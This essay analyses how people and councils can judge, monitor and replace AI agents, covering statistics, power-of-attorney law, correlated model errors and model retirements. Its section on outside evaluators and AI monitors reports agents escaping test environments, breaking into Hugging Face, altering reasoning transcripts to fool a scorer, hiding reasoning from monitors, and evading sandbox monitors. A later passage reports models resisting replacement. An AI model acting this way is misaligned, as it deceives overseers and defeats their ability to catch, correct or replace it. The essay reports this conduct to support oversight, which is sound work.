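A principal can't count on watching how an agent works to tell whether it should be replaced. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

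### How many orders Ines would have to check

Even if Ines checks every order against the invoice, ignores everything the agent says about itself and never makes a mistake, she still needs enough orders to judge the agent. An agent that fails on 1% of its orders has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure, while one that fails on 2% has a 13% chance. A clean record of 100 orders therefore makes the better agent more likely, but not by enough for her to be sure which one she has.

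To compare two agents properly, she has to decide how often she is willing to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of calling one agent worse when both are equally good, and to require an 80% chance of noticing when it really is worse. The number of tasks she needs from each agent is then roughly

n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and p̄ is their average. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, this gives

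(0.283 + 0.145)² / 0.01² ≈ 1,800

For 10% and 20%, it gives

(0.831 + 0.421)² / 0.1² ≈ 160

If each agent places ten orders a week, Ines can tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one in about four months. Telling 1% from 2% would take nearly three and a half years, and by then the companies would probably have changed the models behind both agents.

Mistakes in checking make it much harder for a principal to tell which of two agents fails more often. Suppose she misses half of all failures and wrongly counts 2% of good orders as failures. An agent that fails on 1% of orders will appear to fail on 2.48%, and one that fails on 2% will appear to fail on 2.96%. She would need to check about 14,000 orders from each agent to detect the difference.

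This hardly matters for flour. If a botched order costs her $20, an agent with a 2% failure rate costs her, on average, only 20 cents more per order than one with a 1% rate. But if a bad choice of insurance would cost her $50,000, the same difference is worth $500 per policy. She also buys only one policy a year, so she has fewer chances to observe bad insurance choices than botched flour orders.

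### Removals that an ordinary principal can get right

Ines can safely dismiss an agent for a single breach of a limit she wrote down. She can also replace a buying agent that fails often, if she splits her orders at random between two agents for a few months and counts the failures. She can judge whether an agent understands what she wants, though few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents.

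A principal who uses an agent to place orders could test whether it saves her time. Each morning she would toss a coin to decide whether to use it, then record how long the ordering took, for long enough to see a pattern. Few people will bother. Without such a test, her feeling that the agent saves her hours is a poor reason to keep it.

Late results are less useful than they seem. If Ines's bakery floods and the insurer refuses to pay, she will want to dismiss the agent that chose the policy. She may be right, particularly if any competent adviser would have avoided the exclusion. But a reasonable choice can also turn out badly, and one flood can't show how often the agent chooses well. Replacing the agent at that point would also be too late to prevent the loss.

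For repairs, legal advice and other credence goods, a principal shouldn't replace an AI agent merely because its advice seems poor, or keep one because its advice sounds convincing. She has better grounds for replacing an agent if it lied about something she can check, such as whether it asked for a second quote.

Unlike Ines, the city council could review 1,800 decisions without waiting three years, because its housing system makes thousands a year. But it would need reviewers who can tell a correct decision from an incorrect one, and the housing officers who could do that may already have retired.

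## Can someone else judge on the principal's behalf?

If no one at the council can recognise a wrong decision any longer, the council can ask an outsider to check, and Ines can do the same with her insurance. The durable power of attorney is already a legal version of this arrangement for principals who can't supervise their agents at all. A person chooses someone to manage her affairs, and the agent's authority continues even if she loses legal capacity through dementia or a stroke.

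### When the principal can no longer watch

The older common law ended an agent's authority when the principal lost capacity. This protected her from an agent she could no longer dismiss, but left nobody to pay her bills unless a court appointed a guardian. Virginia passed the first prototype of a durable power statute in 1954, according to *The Durable Power of Attorney*. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) explains that the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, added durable powers in 1969 as a cheap way to let someone else decide for the principal.

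The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) goes further and makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise. Its drafters recognised that the agent would often act when the principal couldn't monitor him, so they put other safeguards in place of her supervision:

- **Duties.** The agent must follow her reasonable expectations where he knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within his authority. She can't waive these duties, though she can waive others, such as keeping records.
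- **Accounts.** He doesn't have to report regularly. But if a court, the principal, her guardian or a protective agency asks for his accounts, he has 30 days to produce them or explain why he needs up to 30 more.
- **Watchers.** Her spouse, parents, descendants or caregiver can ask a court to review his conduct, and so can anyone else who shows enough interest in her welfare. A draft marked up for Iowa adds anyone she names in the document.
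- **Removal.** The court can grant "appropriate relief", which may include ending his authority. If she still has the capacity to revoke the power herself, she can have the case dismissed.

The drafters kept the list of people who can demand accounts short to protect the principal's privacy. A daughter who suspects her brother of stealing from their mother may therefore have to go to court to see the bank statements. The drafters say that court review may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse, but somebody has to suspect abuse before asking for a review. A principal can also nominate a guardian in advance, to whom the agent would have to answer, but she typically nominates the agent for that role too.

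England and Wales also have a public watchdog, the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG). Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* records more than 1.58 million applications for powers of attorney in a year. Its *Investigations at OPG* (2026) says that people reported more than 11,000 concerns to the office last year, but only about a third fell within its legal powers. In a serious dispute, a court can settle a single decision without removing the agent, as the social care charity SCIE (2025) explains, and Ines would often want that option too.

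Nobody knows how often these safeguards fail. *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 400 confirmed cases of abuse in six American counties. In 47% of them, the abuser had, or claimed to have, authority to decide for the victim, most often under a power of attorney. The sample contains only cases of abuse, so it can't show what share of agents are abusive. But in almost a quarter of the cases, the authorities had already confirmed an earlier report of abuse and had not prevented more of it.

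Relatives often do a poor job of monitoring someone who holds a power of attorney. *Family Dynamics and Elder Financial Exploitation by Family-Member Powers-of-Attorney Agents* (Vincenti and Steinman, 2020) attributes the underreporting of this exploitation and the small number of prosecutions partly to family privacy. For *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023) interviewed members of 24 families in which a relative had stolen from an older person. Interviewees often complained of secrecy about the power of attorney itself.

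Ines is better off than these principals because she can still dismiss her agent and demand its records. But an AI agent has no legal duty of loyalty to her. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train agents to take both into account. Someone would still have to check whether that training worked.

### Outside evaluators

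Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and investigate when something goes wrong. Usually either the developer invites them or a government employs them.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out having missed better ones. It also couldn't question the main model involved.

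The company under investigation largely controls what an outside evaluator sees, and often chooses the evaluator too. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned to have METR review incidents involving Anthropic's models. An evaluator chosen by the company can still disagree with it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low.

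A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's business, but it can still make serious mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's tests used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It reported the incident itself, but a less candid evaluator might not have.

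These evaluators can tell Ines whether a model is likely to break into someone's computer, but they don't tell her whether it reads insurance policies properly.

### Auditors and citizen panels

The principal could hire a professional, such as an insurance broker, to check the agent's work. Suppose one policy in fifty has a gap that would cost her $50,000 and the broker spots 80% of such gaps. The check saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800 per policy, so a fee of $300 is worth paying. If the broker finds a gap, she can refuse the policy without having to decide whether to replace the agent.

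The broker may have a conflict of interest, though. Many brokers earn commission from insurers, which gives them a reason to find fault with a policy they didn't sell. An auditor paid by the agent's own company has a reason to overlook faults. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts while also earning consulting fees from Enron.

Recent evidence on auditing AI comes mostly from developers auditing their own models. A January 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the company's pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch.

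Developers can also look inside a model, which Ines's broker can't do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description preserved much of the information. Auditors used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors need to know this because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

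A city could instead choose a panel of residents by lot, much like Vandamme's jury, to examine a sample of housing decisions and hear from the supplier and the tenants. If 15 residents are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time. But if a persuasive presentation reduces each resident's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right about 35% of the time. The residents would also all hear the same presentation, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

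The evidence on such panels is indirect. The sentencing experiment that Huber and Gordon describe suggests that a panel with the full facts would judge better than an electorate that relies on the news. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems are more persuasive than champion debaters, which is a good reason not to let the housing system argue its own case. The panel would also need independent experts to explain what makes a decision correct.

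### AI monitors

Hiring a broker to check every order would be too expensive, and a citizen panel would be too slow. An AI monitor could check everything Ines's agent does. The company that runs the agent usually appoints the monitor, although Ines could buy one from somebody else. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced model review another's actions and the reasoning the other model writes while planning them.

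OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself after the event, but it is plausible because the agents left so much in writing.

Future monitors may have less written reasoning to check. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarises the institute's tests. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

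In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. One model was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitors useful. But Taylor and colleagues find that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they expected.

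One response is to monitor a model's internal activity as well as its words and actions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have shifted towards such work, partly because models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Lindsey says this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activity. The team has also devoted much effort to investigating why models misbehaved in recent incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift towards practical uses by Google DeepMind's researchers.

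### What a monitor is worth to Ines

In the earlier example, there was a 20% chance that Ines's agent was bad, a bad agent cost her $100 over the year, and switching cost $10. Replacing a bad agent saved her $70 on average, while replacing a good one cost her $30. Now *h* is the share of bad agents that a monitor catches and *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. If she replaces her agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the monitor is worth

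0.2 × *h* × $70 − 0.8 × *f* × $30 = $14*h* − $24*f*

| Bad agents caught | Good agents wrongly flagged | Value to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $6.40 |
| 50% | 20% | $2.20 |
| 50% | 5% | $5.80 |
| 30% | 20% | Nothing, because she should ignore it |

A monitor that correctly identifies 80% of good agents and 80% of bad ones is worth $6.40 a year before its fee. If bad agents learn to hide, it may catch only half of them and still wrongly flag 20% of the good ones, which lowers its value to $2.20. If it catches fewer than about 34% of bad agents, Ines does better without it.

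False alarms matter almost as much as missed faults. A monitor that catches half of bad agents but wrongly flags 5% of good ones is worth $5.80, nearly as much as the first monitor. A cautious company might prefer a monitor that flags everything suspicious, but Ines would bear the cost of needless replacements.

She can also lose money by trusting a monitor too much. Suppose she pays $5 for one that she believes catches 80% of bad agents, but it actually catches only 50%. She loses $2.80 on average. If the year passes without an alarm, she will put the chance that her agent is bad at 6%, when it is about 14%.

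### Who can remove the monitor?

Ines hired a monitor because she couldn't judge her agent, so she may be no better at judging the monitor. She could hire a second monitor to watch the first, but then someone would have to watch the second.

The best reply is that a monitor can be much easier to test than an agent. A consumer group could ask insurance experts to write 20 policies with serious gaps and see how many the monitor finds. If the pass mark is 14, a monitor that catches 80% of gaps will pass about 91% of the time, while one that catches half will pass only about 6%. The group would also need to include sound policies to count false alarms. It would need the experts only once, and thousands of bakers could use the results. But planted gaps may be easier to find than the ones a clever agent hides.

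Another reply is that watchers can check each other, so none has to be at the top. American law does a little of this. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent who knows that another agent has breached a duty to the principal must tell her or, if she has lost capacity, take reasonable steps to protect her. But the drafters don't encourage principals to appoint two agents at once. They warn that a principal would have more to monitor while she can still supervise, and that the agents might fight for control of her property once she can't.

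Two monitors can help Ines, depending on how she uses them. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. If she replaces her agent when either raises an alarm, they catch 96% of bad agents but flag 36% of good ones, and together they are worth $4.80, less than one alone. If she waits until both raise an alarm, they catch 64% of bad agents and flag only 4% of good ones, and are worth $8. But if both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and she would then be paying for a second monitor that adds nothing.

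Courts and regulators are a third way to stop the regress. They have faults too, but they work in public and answer to someone other than the agent's supplier. However, a court can't notice a bad agent on its own, so a relative, a customer or a monitor must still bring the case.

These replies don't give Ines a perfect monitor, but they do show that she can get useful help without understanding insurance, as long as someone who does understand it has tested the monitor and has no stake in the result. If the agent's supplier both provides the monitor and reports how well it works, she has little reason to rely on it.

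### Rules that need less judgement

Ines can also limit the damage from a bad agent without anyone identifying it as bad. The simplest way is to give its authority an expiry date, as MakerDAO does with its one-year contracts. If she forgets about the agent, its access to her bank account still ends. But its authority could also run out at a bad moment, such as the night before her insurance needs renewing. Expiry would be worse for a principal with dementia, who couldn't sign a new power of attorney. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a power therefore doesn't lapse just because time has passed, unless the document sets an end date.

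The Act does automatically end a spouse's authority as agent if either spouse files for divorce, unless the document says otherwise. Nobody has to prove that the agent did anything wrong. Ines could have a similar rule that suspends her agent's access whenever the company changes the underlying model or is sold. The rule would cause interruptions, perhaps several a year, even though most of the new models would probably be fine.

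Compulsory renewal lets her keep an agent she likes, but only if she actively chooses to. It takes her a few minutes, and she may renew without checking the agent's work, just as most of Habermolt's users never corrected their agents. Renewal would be more useful if she had to do something specific first, such as comparing three recent flour orders with another bakery's prices.

Rotation replaces the agent on schedule, however well it seems to be doing. With Ines's figures, this doesn't improve the average agent, since each new one also has a 20% chance of being bad. Over ten years she can expect to lose $200 to bad agents whether she rotates or not, and nine changes cost her another $90. The $90 buys protection against the worst case. She has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to bad agents if she keeps one agent for ten years, but only about a one in ten million chance if she changes every year.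 With yearly changes, she will probably still have at least one bad year.

A new agent may also discover what the old one did wrong, as a new bookkeeper sometimes discovers a theft. But each replacement loses what the old agent had learned about the bakery, and replacing the agent achieves little if the new one runs on the same model under a different name.

Ines can learn more from periodic trials against a rival, though they take more work. Before each renewal, she could ask two agents to choose a policy separately and pay the broker only if they disagree. Suppose each agent independently makes a bad choice 20% of the time, and they agree whenever both choose well or both choose badly. In 100 trials, they disagree 32 times. Her own agent makes 20 bad choices, and the rival disagrees with 16 of them. She catches 80% of her agent's bad choices for about a third of the broker's fees, without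 having to know which agent is right. In practice, two good agents will often choose different policies, so she would need the broker more often.

The council could do the same with its housing system by running a rival system on 1,000 old applications and asking retired housing officers to judge the cases where the two disagree. Most importantly, it would need a rival that could do the job. It would also have to pay for that system and share tenants' records with another company.

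## Is there a better agent to put in its place?

Once the council switches off its housing system, something else has to sort the applications the next day. Removing an agent helps only if its replacement does the job better and the work continues through the change. The best evidence on successors comes from Peru, where removing a mayor changed who wanted the job.

### Who ran for mayor after a recall

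Artiles et al. compared the candidates for mayor in Peruvian municipalities where the previous mayor had narrowly lost a recall vote with those in municipalities where the mayor had narrowly survived one. Comparing all recalls would be misleading, because places that remove their mayor by a wide margin may have had worse mayors or more bitter politics to begin with. A few ballots decide a close vote, and the two groups of municipalities had similar mayors and election results beforehand.

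After a removal, the candidates in the next regular election were less qualified:

| | Average candidate in these municipalities | Difference after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 13.5 | 0.5 fewer |
| Attended university | 39% | 8 points lower |
| Stopped at secondary school | 34% | 8 points higher |
| Had worked in the public sector | 57% | 11 points lower |
| Years of experience as a mayor | 0.9 | 0.4 fewer |

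Where at least 75% of people spoke Quechua or Aymara, fewer indigenous candidates ran. Some of these estimates are imprecise, and the half-year gap in education could be due to chance, but the evidence for the gap in university attendance is stronger. The number of candidates hardly changed, so less qualified people seem to have replaced more qualified people who did not run.

Artiles et al. think potential candidates learn from a recall that a rival can remove a mayor however well she governs. They then expect a shorter time in office, and people with good jobs have the most to lose by running. Judging by their age and education, the candidates who ran after a removal would have earned about 11% less in private work. Much of the drop in candidates' education came from places where the recall's organiser had run for office in the previous election. The drop did not depend on how much of the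 budget the removed mayor had spent.

The drop also appeared in municipalities that held no recall but had a neighbour within two hours' drive that removed its mayor. Candidates there had 0.9 fewer years of education than candidates near a mayor who survived a recall. This is good evidence for the explanation, because these places still had their own mayor and council, and the main change was that people had heard about the neighbour's recall.

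Voters made up for most of the damage by choosing the better candidates. The new mayors had only about 0.2 fewer years of education, a gap that could be due to chance. But the municipalities that had removed a mayor later spent about a third less and collected almost 40% less revenue. Artiles et al. can't tell whether this happened because the mayors were slightly weaker or because their opponents were weaker and watched them less carefully.

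When a mayor was recalled, the first councillor on the list normally took over until the next regular election. Fewer than 18% of removals led to a mid-term election, so voters usually didn't choose the immediate successor. After a 2012 reform let mayors pick their own successors, only 29 municipalities held a recall vote in the 2014 term. Many organisers had apparently cared more about who would get the job than about how the mayor was doing it.

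### Would good AI suppliers drop out too?

The company behind an AI model, not the model itself, decides which customers to serve, much as a politician decides whether to run for office. Suppose a company pays insurance experts to test its agent for small businesses and recovers the money only if customers stay. If bakers leave whenever a rival runs a good advertisement, a company that could sell to banks instead may give up on bakeries, and companies with no better options will serve them. In Zhang and Xu's model of platforms, providers similarly invest less when someone can shut them out for reasons unrelated to their work.

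In the earlier example, each replacement had a 20% chance of being bad, and a sign that was correct 90% of the time made Ines's right of removal worth $10.20 a year. If careless dismissals raised the share of bad replacements to 30%, that value would fall to $7.60. She would also find it harder to pick the best of a weaker field than Peru's voters did, because they could see who had been to university or run a town before.

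The effect is probably weaker for AI suppliers than for mayors. A recall ends a mayor's job, but a supplier with 10,000 customers loses little when one leaves. Peru's abler candidates also seem to have been deterred by removals that had nothing to do with performance. A supplier that expects to lose customers over missed deadlines and unauthorised payments has a reason to prevent those faults. Ines therefore has little to fear from dismissing agents for faults she can check.

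### A successor with the same fault

The $10.20 also depends on the new agent being unrelated to the old one. Suppose Ines's agent is bad because it overlooks exclusions for water damage. If the new agent runs on a similar model, it may overlook them too.

Say the successor is bad 80% of the time when the present agent is bad, and 5% of the time when the present agent is good. Successors are still bad 20% of the time overall, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, so the agents on offer look no worse than before. Among 100 people in Ines's position, 18 with a bad agent and 8 with a good one get a warning. If all 26 switch, the group's gains and losses are:

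- $1,800 saved by getting rid of 18 bad agents
- $260 spent on switching
- $1,440 lost to bad successors by the 18 people who had a bad agent (18 × 0.8 × $100)
- $40 lost to bad successors by the 8 people who had a good one (8 × 0.05 × $100)

The group gains $60, so the right of removal is worth 60 cents each.

Better judgement about when to replace an agent hardly helps if the replacement is related to the original. Even if the warnings were always correct, the right to replace the agent would be worth $2, compared with $14 when replacements are unrelated. A council that paid for an excellent monitor and then bought the same model from another company would waste most of the money.

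The same sum works for any degree of similarity. Let *r* be the correlation between the two agents' faults, where 0 means that the old agent's faults tell Ines nothing about the new one's and 1 means that the two are always alike. The successor is then bad with probability 0.2 + 0.8*r* if the old agent was bad and 0.2 − 0.2*r* if it was good. The right of removal is worth

$10.20 − $12.80*r*

In the example *r* is 0.75. At about 0.8 the right is worth nothing, and Ines should ignore the warning.

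### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

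Newer results support this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading decisions and examined the part of each decision not explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value. More capable models were more alike in this unexplained part. Sharing a provider made no clear difference, although seven models are too few to rule out a small one.

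We can put measured correlations into the formula to estimate how such overlap could affect Ines's right of removal. The estimate is rough because the correlations are for mistakes on single questions, while the formula is about whether a whole agent is bad. But whether a model notices a water-damage exclusion is also a single question. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the correlation between separate runs of the same model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation within and between families of models, where a family is all the models from one developer.

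| Ines's replacement | Correlation | Value of the right of removal |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 0.68 | $1.50 |
| Another model from the same family (Chen) | 0.53 | $3.40 |
| A model from a different family (Chen) | 0.46 | $4.30 |
| An unrelated agent | 0 | $10.20 |

Switching to a different model family helps, but by less than a dollar. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a similar result for pairs of models used to check claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered as well as their similarity.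 Ines may therefore do better with a more accurate successor than with one that only comes from a different family.

On some questions no replacement would help. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. Adding more judges doesn't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent judges would. A principal who counts nine approvals as nine separate reasons to keep an agent will be far too confident.

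A better adviser may exist without anyone being able to find it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of them. But the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so a client who sought a second opinion might hear the same mistake again. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%.

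Shared mistakes would also matter to tenants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some were presumably weak applicants whom any good system would have ranked low. But if one housing system wrongly puts a tenant at the bottom of its list, she can't assume the next will treat her differently.

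Sometimes the fault is in the instructions rather than the model. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran a million tests on them. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If Ines's instructions still said only "bread flour", a new agent could easily buy the same low-protein flour as the old one, so she should reread them before she blames the agent.

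### What it costs to switch

The formula uses a switching cost of $10. Each additional $10 reduces the value of the right by $2.60, because 26 in every 100 people switch. The right becomes worthless when switching costs about $49 with unrelated replacements, but only about $12 with the successor that is bad in 80% of the cases where the old agent was.

Much of the downside of replacing an agent is lost context. Ines's agent has learned that one supplier delivers late on Mondays and that she bakes half as much in August. She never wrote this down, so a new agent will have to learn it by making mistakes.

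People also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Ines used to get three insurance quotes every January, but after five years with an agent she no longer knows which insurers cover bakeries. Even an agent that does well for years becomes harder to replace, just because nobody has needed to do its job.

Ines can end the agent's authority immediately, as Angove's did with D&D Wines, but she may still owe the rest of a year's subscription under her contract, which would add to the cost of replacing the agent.

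Some tasks will be half finished when Ines dismisses her agent. It may have ordered flour that hasn't arrived, and it may be handling a refund claim that expires on Friday. A new agent that doesn't know about the flour may order it again, and if nobody tells it about the refund, she will lose the money. She might do better to stop the old agent from starting anything new and give it a week to finish, unless she is dismissing it for misusing her accounts.

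Other acts can't be undone. Removing an agent doesn't unsend an email or recover a deleted file, just as changing a Habermolt profile didn't correct an agent's earlier contributions. That is a reason to require approval before such acts, since dismissing the agent afterwards can't prevent them. The loss is the same whoever does the job next, so it doesn't justify keeping a bad agent.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

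In some tests, AI models have tried to avoid being replaced after learning they were about to be. In public, though, the strongest resistance has come from users.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, after thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for.

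Two studies looked at what the protesters wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% expressed an attachment to it. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to losing the choice, and posts about lost choice were more likely to mention users' rights.

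*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 28% the lack of an equivalent, and about 11% personal support or a history of working together. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch.

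Neither study shows what most users thought, because people who post under a protest hashtag are unusually committed. The protesters may also have been wrong about which model served them better. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for flattery in April 2025, and people tend to trust a flattering adviser more. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model attuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An agent could then become hard to remove because its principal likes it, even if it serves her badly.

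But some of the objections were reasonable whatever the model's faults. Someone who had spent months learning to get good work out of GPT-4o lost much of the benefit of that effort, even if its successor was more capable. She was also best placed to know how much her work had suffered.

### When the supplier makes the change

GPT-4o's users had not asked for a new agent, and they had about two weeks' notice before the model was finally retired. Wu describes an earlier change that gave them even less control. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so a user who later complained about an answer might have blamed the wrong model.

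The replacement may not last long either. OpenAI had said that users' feedback about GPT-4o helped improve GPT-5.1 and other models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. In November OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, another popular model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6's fans consider its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior.

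Businesses usually get more time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that these customers move to the newest models automatically but can turn on some older ones for a limited period. OpenAI gave developers who build products on its models six months' notice that GPT-5.1 would shut down for them too, on 1 April 2027, and recommended a replacement. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down on the same day as the model they are based on. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on such training would be wasted.

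Suppliers have good reasons to retire models, since running dozens of old ones is expensive and some have faults that newer ones don't. In *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, Caswell (2026) reports that companies rarely delete a retired model. Some models keep running behind the scenes, and at least one company puts its old models in storage. The supplier could therefore reverse a bad replacement, as OpenAI did in August 2025, but a single customer like Ines can't force it to.

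### What to keep ready

A principal can prepare for a change before she knows whether she or the supplier will make it. The most useful preparation is a second agent she has already tested. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can exaggerate how different the models are, and recommends testing how they behave. Ines should test the second agent on the cases the first one got wrong, because a general test would mostly measure what both do well.

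Suppose such a test always revealed a bad successor. In the example where the right was worth 60 cents, 18 people correctly learn that their agent is bad. On average, 3.6 of them find that the successor is good, and each saves $90 by switching. Of the 8 people with false alarms, 7.6 switch to another good agent and waste $10 each. The group gains $248, or about $2.50 per person, minus the cost of the tests. The other 14.4 people with bad agents learn that the successor would be just as bad, so they save the cost of switching and can look for a third agent.

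A second agent can be useful even if it shares many of the first one's faults. Ron and colleagues' programs shared many failures, but having three versions vote cut the average from 387 failures per million tests to 131. Ines doesn't need three agents to buy flour, but she could give a second one a tenth of her orders, so that it already has accounts with her suppliers and knows about Mondays when she needs it.

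She should also keep records that another agent can use, including her current instructions, a list of unfinished tasks with their deadlines, and the accounts the agent can reach. The records need to be somewhere the agent's supplier can't close. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave users of Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, less than six months to move their work before it was due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

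But records can pass on mistakes. If the old agent wrongly noted that Ines's policy "covers water damage", the new one may rely on that note, even if it runs on a different model. Ines should keep the policy itself and the original invoices, and have the new agent read them before the old agent's notes.

Finally, someone other than the agent should still be able to do the work. Ines could order the supplies herself for one week every three months, so that she remembers how to do it and knows what flour costs. She could also keep the name of an insurance broker who already knows the bakery.

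The council needs a replacement that is ready to take over, not just a named one. Suppose two housing officers cost it $120,000 a year, and there is a 5% chance each year that it will have to switch the system off. The officers could train others, so the council would recover in one month instead of twelve. If each month of disruption costs $300,000, keeping the officers saves an average of 0.05 × 11 × $300,000 = $165,000 a year, which is more than they cost. They would have to keep deciding some real applications by hand, or they would lose the skill too. The council could compare those decisions with the system's to learn whether the system needs replacing.
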